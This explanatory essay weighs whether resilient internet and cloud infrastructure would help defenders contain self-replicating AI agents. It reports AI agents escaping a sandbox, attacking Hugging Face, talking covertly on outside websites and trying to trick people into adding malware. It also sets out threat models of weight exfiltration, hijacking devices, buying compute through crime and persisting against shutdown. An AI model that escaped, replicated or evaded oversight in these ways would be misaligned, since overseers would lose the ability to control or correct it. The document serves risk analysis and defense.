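# How the resilience of the internet and the cloud affects the containment of self-replicating AI agents

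## Resilient infrastructure, self-replicating agents and what containment requires

A self-replicating AI agent is an AI system that can set up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. Its copies would most likely run on the internet, a network of many separately owned networks, and in the cloud, the large data centers where companies rent out computers to the public. Engineers built both to keep working when parts fail. Both have spare copies of data and spare routes for traffic, no single owner runs either one, and software automatically replaces much of what breaks.

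People disagree about what this resilience would mean if an AI agent went rogue (acted outside what its developer or operator intended, whatever the cause) and began to spread. Some think the agent would become resilient too, because its copies would run in many places, nobody would control all the machines, and new copies would appear as fast as people deleted the old ones. Others think the resilience would help the companies that run the machines, which would use it to remove the agent. The question became more pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI said that its models had left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for hosting AI models and datasets, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

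The word "resilience" covers redundancy, decentralization and self-healing. Arguments go wrong when people treat these as the same thing, because an agent could benefit from one and not the others.

### Redundancy

Redundancy means keeping spare copies or routes so that one failure doesn't stop a service. The classic analysis is *On Distributed Communications*, a Cold War memorandum for the RAND Corporation in which the engineer Paul Baran (1964) asked how several hundred communications stations could stay in contact after an enemy attack.

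In a *centralized* network, every station connects to one hub, so destroying the hub stops all communication. A *decentralized* network, as he uses the term, joins several of these star-shaped networks, and losing a few hubs can still disable it. A *distributed* network is a mesh with no hubs, in which each station links to several neighbors.

Baran studied how many spare links a mesh needs to withstand attack. He assigned a redundancy level of one to a network with the smallest number of links that would connect all its stations, and a level of two to a network with twice as many. He then simulated attacks on a grid of 324 stations, counting a station as a survivor only if it was undamaged and could still reach the largest surviving group. If each station has an even chance of destruction, no more than about half can survive, however they are linked. At a redundancy level of only about three,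 almost none of the undamaged stations were cut off from the largest group, even under very heavy attack. Links could be out of order half the time with little effect, as long as the stations themselves worked.

An attacker needs 288 weapons to cut a network in two across 32 links with better than 90% confidence, if each weapon has a 50% chance of hitting. That is nine weapons per link, because a single surviving link would keep the two parts connected. Baran described the aim as imposing on the enemy "the price of destroying n of n stations."

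But in the same simulations, meshes held up as the attack grew, then fell apart quickly once the attack passed a certain level.

The spare routes protect communication by carrying an agent's traffic around a broken cable, just as they would an email, but they don't keep the agent's own machine switched on. However, Baran counted an isolated station as a loss, whereas an isolated copy of an agent might keep running and start spreading again later. Whether it could depends on what the copy carries with it, which is discussed below.

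### Decentralization

A mesh also needs a way to choose routes, and Baran compared two. In the first, engineers pick three separate paths between each pair of stations in advance. In the second, each station picks the next step using what it has recently observed of the network. The first method did markedly worse with even slightly unreliable parts, since all three paths might run through damage. With the second, stations choose the path after the damage has occurred, and there is no central control point for an enemy to destroy.

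That is decentralized *routing*, which doesn't determine who owns the stations. One company could own every machine in a perfect mesh and switch them all off the same day. Containment depends on ownership, so from here on "decentralization" means spreading control over many owners and countries, with no single point of command. (The memorandum uses the word for a network with several hubs.) If copies of an agent are on machines belonging to forty companies in a dozen countries, somebody has to persuade or compel all forty to act, though each can act on its own machines without asking the others.

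### Self-healing

Self-healing means automatically replacing failed parts to restore a state that someone has specified.

Suppose a company runs its website on Kubernetes, a widely used program that manages software across a group of machines (a *cluster*). An engineer wants three copies of the website running at all times, and writes a short instruction containing a template for a copy and the number three. O'Reilly's *ReplicaSets*, a textbook chapter, likens this to a cookie cutter combined with a desired number of cookies. Under the rules in Kubernetes' *ReplicaSet*, a page of the program's manual, this is what happens next:

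1. The program starts three copies. As long as the number running matches the number in the instruction, it does nothing more.
2. Someone kills one copy, or the machine under it dies. Two are left, so the program makes a fourth from the template, and three are running again.
3. Someone adds an extra copy by hand. If it fits the description in the instruction, the program takes charge of it, finds one too many, and shuts the surplus down.
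4. The engineer deletes the instruction. All the copies stop, and nothing replaces them.

Terminating individual copies does not stop the agent while the instruction to replace them is still in place. Someone with access to that instruction can stop all the copies with one command.

(There is a wrinkle in step 4. Kubernetes deletes the copies along with the instruction by default, but the engineer can choose to delete the instruction alone. The orphaned copies then carry on until something kills them. At that point nothing replaces them, unless someone has meanwhile written a new instruction that fits them, in which case the program adopts them.)

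Self-healing therefore benefits whoever controls the instruction. If an intruder tampers with one copy of the website, the company can kill it and get a clean one from the template. But if the intruder changes the template, self-healing produces tampered copies as fast as anyone kills them.

Kubernetes also replaces lost copies only on machines that it manages, and it won't move them to another company's data center. The cloud's ability to repair itself therefore helps a spreading agent less than it may seem to. If the agent reached a second owner's machines, a different instruction would be in force there, under that owner's control.

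### What an agent is made of

The website in the example is one piece of software. An AI agent is more of an assembly. To run, it needs:

- *weights*, the large file of numbers that makes up the trained AI model;
- a *scaffold*, the ordinary software and text files that turn the model into an agent, for instance by letting it run commands and keep notes;
- *compute*, the processors and memory that run the model;
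- *credentials*, such as the passwords, keys and payment details that open accounts and machines;
- a *network* connection, to reach other machines and often to join its own parts together.

An agent's weights and scaffold can be on different machines, and with a commercial model they usually are. The weights stay on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, while the scaffold runs on someone's laptop or rented machine and sends the model a request for each step. "The agent copied itself" can therefore mean that it copied only the scaffold or that it copied the weights too.

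In one form of self-replication, the agent copies its own weights to new machines. The new copy then needs nothing further from the developer. But the agent has to transfer a very large file out of one set of machines and onto another with enough compute to run the model.

In the other, the agent copies only a few text files and keeps using a model that someone else hosts. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from March 2026, calls these agents personality self-replicators because the files hold the agent's name, character and standing instructions. Its main example is OpenClaw, a free program for running agents, which became hugely popular early in 2026. In the essay's harmless scenario, a user named Alice tells her agent to copy itself to a rented server. While she sleeps, the agent uses her account to rent the server, installs the freely available software, copies its personality files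 across and starts the second instance. In the worrying scenarios, Alice is no longer paying attention, or no human controls the new server.

The difference in size is enormous. The files that set one OpenClaw agent apart from another come to about 50 kilobytes. For the weights the essay assumes a model with 500 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the file) at two bytes each, which makes a terabyte, or 20 million times as much. Even an agent with a full megabyte of notes and history could upload it in about a second over a slow home connection. A terabyte on the same line would take more than nine days. (On a data-center link a thousand times faster, it would take about 13 minutes. So size alone doesn't keep weights in, and developers have to limit how much data can leave their servers.)

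Each copy of the small kind of replicator cannot work without outside services. A hosting company owns the server, a model provider answers the requests, and both will probably want money over time. Hosting, model access and money are therefore potential *chokepoints*, services or resources that many copies depend on and that someone can cut off. *Personality Self-Replicators* considers all three, along with security flaws in the agents' own software, and describes a limitation of each. Agents can switch model providers, they may be able to move to new cryptocurrency tokens faster than anyone can shut the old ones down, and developers patch security flaws. The essay rates shutdown as anything from simple to "very difficult," with the hardest cases being agents that run on a system with no ordinary host and also use an open-weight model, which no company can withdraw because anyone can download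 and run its weights.

An agent built on an open-weight model doesn't need to smuggle out its weights, because they are already public. It still needs a machine big enough to run them.

The essay expects small agents, which don't carry their own weights, to appear sooner and do less damage than agents that do. It compares the small agents to computer viruses and expects them to cause scams, spam and wasted compute. It considers weight-carrying agents more dangerous because a model that could steal its own weights from a guarded company would probably have many other capabilities. That reasoning fits closed models much better than open-weight models, whose weights don't have to be stolen.

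### Containment and eradication

To stop either kind of agent, defenders have to detect, identify, isolate and remove it, and prevent its return.

Every other step in containment depends on detection. Ritika Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what AI can do, and that nobody can contain what they can't see. A copy that does nothing flagrant may be hard to spot. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that it looks to a hosting company like one more small web application that sends requests to a language model.

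Identifying the agent means working out what it is, which machines and accounts it has reached, and which credentials it holds. Responders also need a way to distinguish it from the many legitimate agents that run unattended on rented servers. Its copies may also diverge, because an agent that can edit its own personality files can change them a great deal and still work. A search for files identical to one copy's may therefore miss its descendants.

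Isolation cuts a copy off from the network and its credentials, often leaving it running so that investigators can examine it. An engineer using Kubernetes can take a suspect copy out of service for study by changing its label. Kubernetes will then promptly start a replacement, following the instruction described in the website example. This is convenient if only the suspect copy is faulty, but a replacement made from a faulty template will have the same fault.

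Removal means deleting the copy and usually rebuilding the machine, because an intruder may have changed other things on it. To prevent a return, responders change passwords and keys, close the original way in, and delete any instruction or stored file that would bring the agent back. The security company Conscia reports that after the 2026 attack, Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, changed credentials, tightened its controls and improved its alerts. The risk of a return is easy to underrate. The Emotet malware, for example, was spreading again within a year of a 2021 police operation across eight countries.

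*Containment* means stopping further spread and harm, even if some copies remain. *Eradication* means removing every working copy and preventing its return, which is much harder. Suppose responders have a 99% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others. With 100 copies, the chance of finding all of them is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. With 1,000 copies, it is about 1 in 23,000. Defenders here face the same n-of-n problem as the attackers in Baran's memorandum, who have to hit every target.

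That calculation, however, depends heavily on the assumption that the copies are independent. If 1,000 copies all rely on one model provider, and the provider refuses to serve them, they all stop together without anyone having to find them individually. Containment is also easier than the calculation suggests, because it can succeed while some copies survive, provided that copies disappear faster than new ones start and the remaining ones can't do much.

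*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an exercise in Washington in which the players faced an openly rogue AI. They took a few months to shut it down internationally, even unplugging the servers. By then a copy was hiding on a few computers, and the players largely agreed that it would find a way back to power. In the terms above, they had removed most of the AI but, by their own assessment, had neither eradicated nor contained it. The players were in a game and assumed a superintelligent opponent, so the exercise is evidence of what informed people fear rather than of what would happen. A leftover copy of a much less capable AI might do nothing.

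### What had happened by October 2026

News reports in 2026 used "rogue AI" and "broke out" to describe many different things. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (9 October 2026), Oliver Sourbut distinguished four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. He wrote that AI systems had already done the first two, while the other two "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby."

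Breaking in means gaining unauthorized access to somebody's system, by technical means or by trickery. Human criminals do it every day, and Sourbut puts the cost in the trillions of dollars a year but still calls it largely manageable. In August 2026, Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* covered a disclosure by the UK's AI Security Institute that AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI had tried, during testing, to trick real people into adding malware to an open-source software project.

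Breaking out means leaving the environment that the operators set up to hold the system, such as a sandbox (a sealed-off test machine). Sourbut uses the Hugging Face attack as a running example.

An AI agent's commands usually run in the sandbox, while its weights are on other servers. The agent can therefore get from the sandbox to the open internet while every step it takes still depends on the company's own processors, which the company can stop. Full escape would require a working system somewhere beyond the reach of its developer and operator. A July 2026 comment on LessWrong, *But have the weights left the server*, argues that this is much harder than leaving a sandbox, partly because of limits on outgoing data, and adds that similar incidents at Anthropic had not extended to other parts of the company's systems. The commenter was replying to someone who wanted proof that no weights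 had left OpenAI, and agreed that publishing the agents' records would help settle the question.

That argument covers agents that carry their weights. A text-file agent could get onto an unsupervised server without moving any weights. Its owner would lose control of it, but the model provider could still intervene. Discussions of "escape" that cover only weights leave out this case.

In insider infiltration, the AI uses access that the organization has given it. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) describes the danger as "a trusted AI insider causing harm to achieve its goals." In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) urge government agencies and contractors to treat the models they deploy as insider risks, since those models may have access to classified information and restricted networks. An AI system with administrator rights over a cluster could change the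 instruction that determines which copies run there, and the cluster's self-healing software would then keep those copies running until a human with the same rights changed the instruction back.

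## The case that a spreading agent could not be switched off

The view that nobody could switch off a spreading agent usually appears in pieces, with a warning in one place and a forecast in another. Put together, the pieces make this argument:

1. To end the spread for good, defenders have to remove every working copy, because one survivor can start again.
2. A copy that carries an open-weight model doesn't need any company's permission to run, so no company can withdraw it.
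3. The copies run on machines that belong to many owners in many countries, and no owner, court or government can switch them all off.
4. When someone fixes the flaw that let the agent into a machine, the agent can look for a different one.
5. The agent gains machines faster than defenders take them away.

So once such an agent has spread widely, nobody can count on switching it off.

People rarely state the condition about speed, but the argument fails without it, however scattered and adaptable the agent is.

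### Survivors and speed

A simple biological model of small populations fits this case fairly well. Each copy of the agent makes new copies at an average rate *b*, and defenders remove each copy at an average rate *d*, regardless of what happens to the others. If *d* is at least as large as *b*, the agent always dies out eventually. If *b* is larger, the chance that *n* copies all die out without starting a new outbreak is (*d*/*b*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *b* is twice *d*, for example, a single surviving copy has a 1 in 2 chance of dying out, while the chance that ten surviving copies all die out is about 1 in 1,000.

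The model overstates the defenders' chances because it treats both rates as fixed. Defenders search hardest during an outbreak. Once the agent seems to be gone, they return to other work and *d* falls, so a surviving copy that they would have found in time a month earlier may now replicate before they find it.

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, described one way an agent could keep multiplying in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024). In this scenario, agents outside anyone's control earn money, partly through crime, and spend it on compute to run more agents. One such crime is business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to get a company to send them money. METR calculated that 5% of the proceeds of this fraud would come to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It found no decisive barrier to a rogue population that could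 do the work of thousands or even millions of people.

Hijacking machines would be cheaper than paying for them. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a post for the AI company Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) consider an agent that takes over household gadgets such as smart ovens and cheap TV boxes. They think it might spread slowly, with a doubling time of days. If the number of infected devices doubled every three days, one would become a million in two months, unless the agent ran out of devices it could enter or people started removing it. A million TV boxes would hold only about 67,000 copies of a model with 26 billion parameters, which needed 15 boxes to run in one of Anthropic's tests.

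### Permission and ownership

Open-weight models matter so much to this argument because small ones, which may have only a few billion parameters, can run on machines that no AI company supervises. As Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, the largest models, some of which may have more than 5 trillion parameters, have to run in data centers, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down.

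The premise about permission doesn't cover text-file agents that use a hosted model, and even an agent with an open-weight model may depend on a company. Zhou and Freeman say such an agent could either carry its weights with it or download them again from a public hub for each new copy. The company that runs the hub can take the file down. Carrying the weights avoids that risk but gives the agent more to move. Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* point out that sending hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. A small model is easier to move, and household networks rarely have anyone monitoring them.

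Scattered ownership makes containment even harder. In the household version, Zhou and Freeman write, there is "no centralized point to shut off." The infected devices would belong to a great many households, few of which would think to check appliances such as ovens. Manufacturers might be able to update their own products, but not those made by other companies.

An agent that buys or rents its machines would also be hard to switch off. Many powerful processors are outside the big cloud companies, and some sellers ask their customers for very little identification. If the United States and its allies tightened the rules, the agent could still use machines in any country that didn't. After consulting experts, METR concluded that competent agents could probably hide most of their computing sites from the authorities.

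The copies would be hardest to eradicate if they worked in dozens or hundreds of separate groups, because investigators who caught one group would then learn little about the rest. Governments have spent heavily on fighting insurgencies and hacker networks but have found them very difficult to eliminate completely. Unlike human groups, though, the groups of copies might all run the same model, so a habit that exposed one group could expose the others.

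### Adaptation

An ordinary *worm* (a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to another) can exploit only a fixed set of flaws. Once manufacturers fix them, it can't get into updated machines until a human writes a new version. An AI agent might not have to wait for a human. Zhou and Freeman expect that it could figure out unfamiliar devices on its own. Researchers call the full ability *autonomous replication and adaptation*, and the adaptation makes comparisons with older malware unreliable.

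The strongest evidence of this resourcefulness comes from OpenAI's agents. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* that, in the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, they found a previously unknown flaw in the infrastructure meant to isolate them. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems had already left about 18,000 posts on a largely dormant German programmers' wiki, despite supposedly having read-only access to the internet. Researchers have since found at least ten more websites that OpenAI's agents used for unauthorized communication, so blocking any one site would have left the agents with the others.

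But as far as anyone has reported, the models behind these agents never left OpenAI's servers, so the company could still stop them all.

The argument's main weakness at present is that each premise is true of some AI system, but no known system satisfies them all. The models that are best at finding new flaws need a data center. Models small enough for household gadgets can do many of the individual steps of replication but can't yet combine them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, falls between these two groups. Nolan reports that it was the only open-weight model to complete every step in Anthropic's simulated network. Zhou and Freeman estimate that if small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2 in a simplified copying exercise by the end of 2026. That exercise is much easier than repeatedly discovering previously unknown flaws.

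### Survival, size and harm

The argument, if sound, shows only that an agent would be hard to eradicate. It doesn't follow that the agent would grow to a large population or do catastrophic harm, though people often infer both. A few hundred copies could survive for years on forgotten machines without multiplying much or doing anything that anyone noticed.

Some of the argument's more careful defenders claim only that rogue agents with roughly human abilities might survive even a concerted international effort to shut them down. They think the world could still keep such agents away from most of the supply of advanced processors, and that the agents' position would get worse as people took more care over who received the newest ones. In their view, an agent would need considerably more than the ability to survive before it could do major damage.

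ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers, who advise making systems harder for replicating agents to infect but also say to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay." This advice is compatible with a future in which replicating agents are a chronic nuisance, as spam is now. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that the risks of autonomous replication may be especially difficult to reverse. It says the consequences could range from a minor annoyance, such as a very persistent spam bot, to costly cyberattacks.

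METR's threat model also includes growth to a very large population, though METR's researchers disagreed about whether rogue agents would reach that scale. Finding no decisive barrier to such growth does not show that it is likely, since the agents would have to compete for money and processors with criminals who use AI themselves and with legitimate companies that have far more of both.

METR also gave lower priority to a dedicated replication threshold, a level of replicating ability at which a developer would have to take extra precautions. There is a reasonable case for this, since an agent may need only decent software skills to copy itself and stay running, while the most alarming scenarios involve expert or superhuman hacking. A model could therefore cross the threshold and still be far from able to cause a disaster. A model that couldn't survive on its own might also do serious damage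 as an insider at the company that built it. Replication tests are more useful for ruling danger out, because a model that clearly can't keep itself running while people try to shut it down probably isn't much of a threat as an independent rogue agent.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, combines all three claims. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), which Franzen quotes, he worries that in 6–12 months (March to September 2027) a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet," a network of hijacked devices that act together under remote instructions. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, but he doesn't predict that a swarm would actually attempt such a takeover. Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that experts doubt it is feasible.

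Amodei's forecast came a month before Zhou and Freeman's post, but the two are about different agents. Zhou and Freeman's slow replicator is a small model on household devices, while Amodei's swarm is a more capable version of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part in that attack, and how well they cooperated seems to have alarmed him most. They divided up the work and shared discoveries, and some risked their own test scores to run experiments whose results might help the group. He called them a "fanatically devoted collective." Such cooperation would help an agent spread, because a copy that found a way into one type of machine could quickly tell all the others. But the copies would have to communicate, and investigators could look for that communication.

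How hard such a botnet would be to stop depends on where its model runs. If the model runs in a data center and sends commands to the hijacked machines, shutting it down leaves only ordinary malware, which may be a nuisance for years but no longer adapts. If the hijacked machines run the model themselves, the full argument that the agent could not be switched off applies.

Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage is enormous, but it isn't obviously a catastrophe on the scale that "taking over the entire internet" suggests. Sourbut estimates that ordinary human cybercrime already costs more than that every year. Amodei is more worried about later damage, which he expects to keep increasing if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

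His remedy is for the whole industry to slow down, which would reduce the chance that anyone builds such a swarm but could help a rogue population that already existed. Normally that population would fall behind the leading companies, because it would have far less compute for improving itself. A slowdown would give it a better chance of catching up, because it wouldn't be bound by the agreement. One reply is that a world able to organize a slowdown could also restrict rogue agents' access to processors. But restricting access might be harder than slowing down the companies, which have employees and are easy to find, while a scattered population of agents may need no human staff.

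## The case that it could be stopped or kept small

A rogue population would need processors and a model to run on them, even if it needed no human staff. Most people who think defenders could win base their case on that need. Some conclude that defenders could stop a spreading agent outright, others only that it would stay small or never become more than a nuisance. An agent that survived for years on a few neglected machines would disprove the first view but fit the second.

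### Models and compute as a leash

Sabin reports how Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, responded to Dario Amodei's forecast of an internet-wide botnet. An ordinary botnet costs very little to run once it has infected its devices, but a swarm of AI agents needs a model and compute for as long as it operates. If the attackers use a commercial model, the company hosting it can watch what they do and cut them off. If they use an open-weight model, they still have to pay for compute. Lee calls this dependence on a model and compute "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet."

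Agents that run on a commercial model are much easier to stop than those that run on an open-weight model, because the company can cut off their access. The cost of compute limits how many copies of an open-weight model can run, but it provides a way to stop them only if the seller of the compute realizes that its customer is an AI agent. Agents that earned more than they spent could keep paying for compute.

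Attackers can also switch from commercial to open-weight models. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, has seen malicious users do this after running into Claude's safeguards. Still, moving to a weaker model is a setback for an agent that has to handle unfamiliar problems on its own for weeks. In a spring 2026 comment under *Personality Self-Replicators*, its author wrote that a major reason to expect little harm from the first wave of such agents was that only a few companies had models good enough for long tasks, so those companies could intervene very effectively. That reason has weakened as open-weight models have improved.

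Lee also assumes that attackers pay for their compute, but they might steal it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype virus from researchers at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and ServiceNow. It breaks into computers and uses their graphics processors to run its own AI model, which then works out how to infect more machines. No model provider can refuse its requests, and the victims pay for the electricity.

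Such an agent still needs to infect machines with good enough processors, and these are much scarcer than the cameras and routers that make up many ordinary botnets. The household replicator that Zhou and Freeman describe would not need them but would spread slowly. An agent can therefore avoid relying on a model provider, paying for compute or needing good processors, but so far each workaround has made the agent less capable, slower or more dependent on scarce machines.

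### The traffic that copying creates

Other practitioners emphasize the size of the models. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could not currently replicate itself because it needs too many resources. He was commenting on an experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, in which AI agents hacked deliberately vulnerable machines and copied themselves onto them. One of the model files the agents copied was about 119 gigabytes.

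Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive cybersecurity, pointed out that an agent would have to send about 100 gigabytes through a company's network every time it hacked a new machine. He compared this to "walking through a fine china store swinging around a ball and chain," as quoted by Landymore in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*.

A replicator that carries its weights has to move them for every copy, while a thief who steals a large file may have to move it only once. Suppose a company's monitoring has only a 5% chance of catching each transfer, independently of the others. The chance that it misses all of the first 100 transfers is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. Catching one transfer wouldn't remove the copies that already existed, but it would start a search for them.

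Smaller models weaken this objection. At half a byte per parameter, a common level of compression, a model with 26 billion parameters takes up about 13 gigabytes, less than many video games. How conspicuous a transfer is also depends on where it happens. A 100-gigabyte file would stand out in an accountant's office, but a company that works with AI models may download several in a day. The machines that can run a large model are often in places where people expect such files.

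### Variety obstructs attackers too

Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, told Axios that taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive, even for AI agents. As Sabin summarizes the objection, the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies that a single takeover is hard to imagine. Dhamani thinks it is more useful to ask "what 'take over' means operationally."

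The variety of systems that makes an agent hard to eradicate therefore also makes it hard for the agent to spread everywhere. A flaw in one company's software does not give access to machines that run something else, and a password for one network usually does not work on another. An agent would have to get into every kind of system to take over the whole internet, which is Baran's *n*-of-*n* problem, but it could survive in just one kind that nobody was cleaning. Dhamani's point is therefore a strong argument against a total takeover, but only a weak reason to think an agent could not persist.

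Variety in software also matters. If forty companies in a dozen countries all use the same software, one flaw exposes all of them. Rahul Madduluri, chief technology officer of the security company Doppel, says agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. He thinks persistent swarms of agents could already cause many billions of dollars in damage.

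Differences between devices may not slow an AI agent as much as they slow ordinary malware. Zhou and Freeman found that a model with 9 billion parameters could get an AI model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. But an agent has to get into an unfamiliar device before it can set up software there.

### How much the experiments prove

O'Reilly thinks Palisade's experiment was probably the first in which an AI model exploited flaws to copy itself onto a new server. But he thinks the results would look far less scary in a real company with "even a medium level of monitoring." He says many test environments are "like soft jelly," and Palisade had put flaws in its servers for the agents to find.

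Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, made a similar criticism of Anthropic's experiments. According to Nolan, Kurtzer objected that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the researchers told the programs to spread, and that the target machines required no password. Kurtzer called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and said it still hadn't demonstrated what its headline claimed.

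These criticisms are fair, but they apply to some claims more than others. Leaving out the password makes it impossible to measure how often an agent would get in, but the test can still show whether the agent can set up a working copy once it is inside. Telling an agent to spread is a reasonable way to test whether it can, but not whether it would try without being told. Many household gadgets are also about as poorly protected as the test machines.

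The attack on Hugging Face is harder to dismiss as a laboratory result, because the agents got into a real company's systems. But it doesn't fully answer O'Reilly, because the agents were taking a hacking test for which OpenAI had turned off some of its safeguards, and nobody has reported that they copied their models onto Hugging Face's machines.

Some critics also suspect Anthropic's motives for giving the warning. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called Anthropic's post an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration." He doesn't think running a small model on cheap televisions amounts to a security crisis. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea of a malicious swarm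 "far-fetched" and complained that anyone can invent science-fiction plots if they don't have to explain how those plots would become reality.

Notch was responding to Amodei's forecast. Anthropic's later experiments address several of the missing steps, though not for the kind of swarm Amodei described. Its researchers also reported that the small models failed to complete the whole process, a result that a company interested only in alarming people would not emphasize. Anthropic may well benefit from a reputation for building powerful AI, but most of the people quoted on either side work for companies that sell software, security or AI. Their motives are a reason to check their claims, but don't show which claims are true.

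### What ordinary defenses can do

A more technical argument for containment comes from Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. He discusses a laboratory worm that used an AI model to plan its attacks and could run the model on machines it had captured. This made it less dependent on any central service, and a widely distributed version might keep working after its creator had gone. But Matsuoka says that four standard measures still break the paths by which it spreads:

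- *segmentation*, which divides a network so that a machine in one part can't reach the others;
- revoking stolen passwords and keys;
- isolating infected machines;
- fixing the flaws that let the worm in.

This conclusion is drawn from the worm's design. The laboratory network was deliberately vulnerable, so the experiment didn't measure how well a defended network would resist. It did reveal a problem with relying on fixes, because the worm read public security notices and used them to exploit three flaws that became known only after its model's training data ended. A company is protected if it installs a fix the day it comes out, but a month's delay gives such a worm a month to use the notice.

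*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers ran a worm inside virtual machines (simulated computers within a real one) and enforced every containment barrier from outside. They assumed that the agent would control anything inside, and on several occasions it did rewrite its own code after failing to break in or copy itself.

The same principle helps defenders in the cloud. Most rented cloud computers are virtual machines, and the cloud company controls the layer underneath, so it can disconnect a machine no matter what the agent has done inside it. A hijacked smart oven has no such layer, although the household's internet provider could still cut its connection.

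Matsuoka also describes AgentWorm, an experiment in which a malicious message got one OpenClaw agent to save harmful instructions and pass them on to others. Warnings written into the agents' instructions reduced the attack's success rate only from 65% to 37%. Running the agents in disposable sandboxes reduced it to zero in the cases the researchers tried, but none of the 82 public OpenClaw configurations they examined had the sandbox turned on.

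Defenses can also help after an agent has gotten in. During the attack on Hugging Face, the agent got permission to propose changes to some of the company's source code and tried to use an automated build system to look for more credentials. Hugging Face's rules about what that system could run blocked the dangerous part of the attempt. Investigators found no sign that the agent had altered any models or software that the company distributes.

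Defenders don't have to block every route to stop an outbreak from growing. Matsuoka illustrates this with two kinds of agents, networked ones and more isolated ones. On average, before anyone removes it, each compromised networked agent compromises *a* = 0.75 other networked agents and *b* = 0.40 isolated ones. Each compromised isolated agent compromises *c* = 0.55 networked agents and *d* = 0.45 isolated ones. Neither kind could sustain an outbreak alone, since *a* and *d* are both below one. But the two kinds can keep infecting each other. The growth factor per round of infection is

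½ × [*a* + *d* + √((*a* − *d*)² + 4*bc*)],

which here is about 1.09. An outbreak of 100 agents would grow to roughly 240 in ten rounds.

In Matsuoka's controlled case, defenders restrict messages between agents, check files before agents can use them, and remove compromised agents faster. The growth factor falls to 0.38, so after about five rounds, 100 compromised agents would dwindle to fewer than one. Much weaker measures might also be enough, since halving *b* alone, from 0.40 to 0.20, would reduce the growth factor to about 0.96, and the outbreak would slowly die out.

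The numbers are invented, so they don't predict how a real outbreak would go. They also stay fixed, whereas an adaptive agent might find a new route after defenders closed an old one. A growth factor of 0.96 would leave very little margin for that.

### Persistence without catastrophe

On the moderate view, some copies might survive all of this without doing catastrophic harm. *Personality Self-Replicators* makes this case most clearly, by comparing the agents to computer viruses. Viruses don't threaten civilization, but people lose money, time and trust because of them, and also spend money on defenses. The essay puts the chance that these small agents would cause serious harm in 2026 below 20%, not counting scams that humans started.

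The author is less confident about later years. Companies might be able to suppress the agents early, "at least for a while," but suppression could become much harder or even impossible once the agents had spread and changed, with the most successful versions making the most copies. In reply to a more worried reader, however, the author points out that many evolutionary lineages go extinct. Whether these agents did so would depend partly on how well they hid from model providers and on whether altered copies usually worked better or worse than their parents.

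Another reader compared partial removal to an unfinished course of antibiotics, which can leave behind the bacteria that are hardest to kill. The reader concluded that defenders shouldn't use a measure unless they are reasonably sure it will remove every replicator of the targeted kind. That advice seems too strict. Removal makes later agents harder to remove only if the survivors were protected by a trait that they pass on to their copies. Many would survive by luck, for example because nobody had checked their server. Waiting for a perfect measure would also let the whole population grow and change. The comparison is a better argument for using several measures at once, so that an agent that can evade one is still likely to face another.

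Jessica Ji, a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in a Reuters report that Geo News republished that recent revelations about rogue AI made it reasonable to consider the possibility of such spread, but that nobody yet knows how likely it is. "It's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed," she said. Whether people could stop the agent is a separate question, and someone might think both that an outbreak is unlikely and that nobody could end one.

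Watkins thinks criminals who use AI agents to speed up familiar attacks are a more realistic near-term worry than an AI spreading on its own. But criminals could also make a self-replicating agent harder to get rid of by paying for its compute, repairing it when it breaks and restarting it after a takedown.

The moderate view is also most convincing while the surviving agents remain weak. *Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that the small, text-file agents will merge into the larger threat once capable models can run outside the companies' control. Anthropic has suggested that replicators on household devices might find ways to reach data-center processors. Old computer viruses kept the abilities they started with, but a neglected population of AI agents might get better models later.

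### The questions that divide the camps

The disagreement is about six questions, and the answers may differ for a small model on household devices and a large one in a data center.

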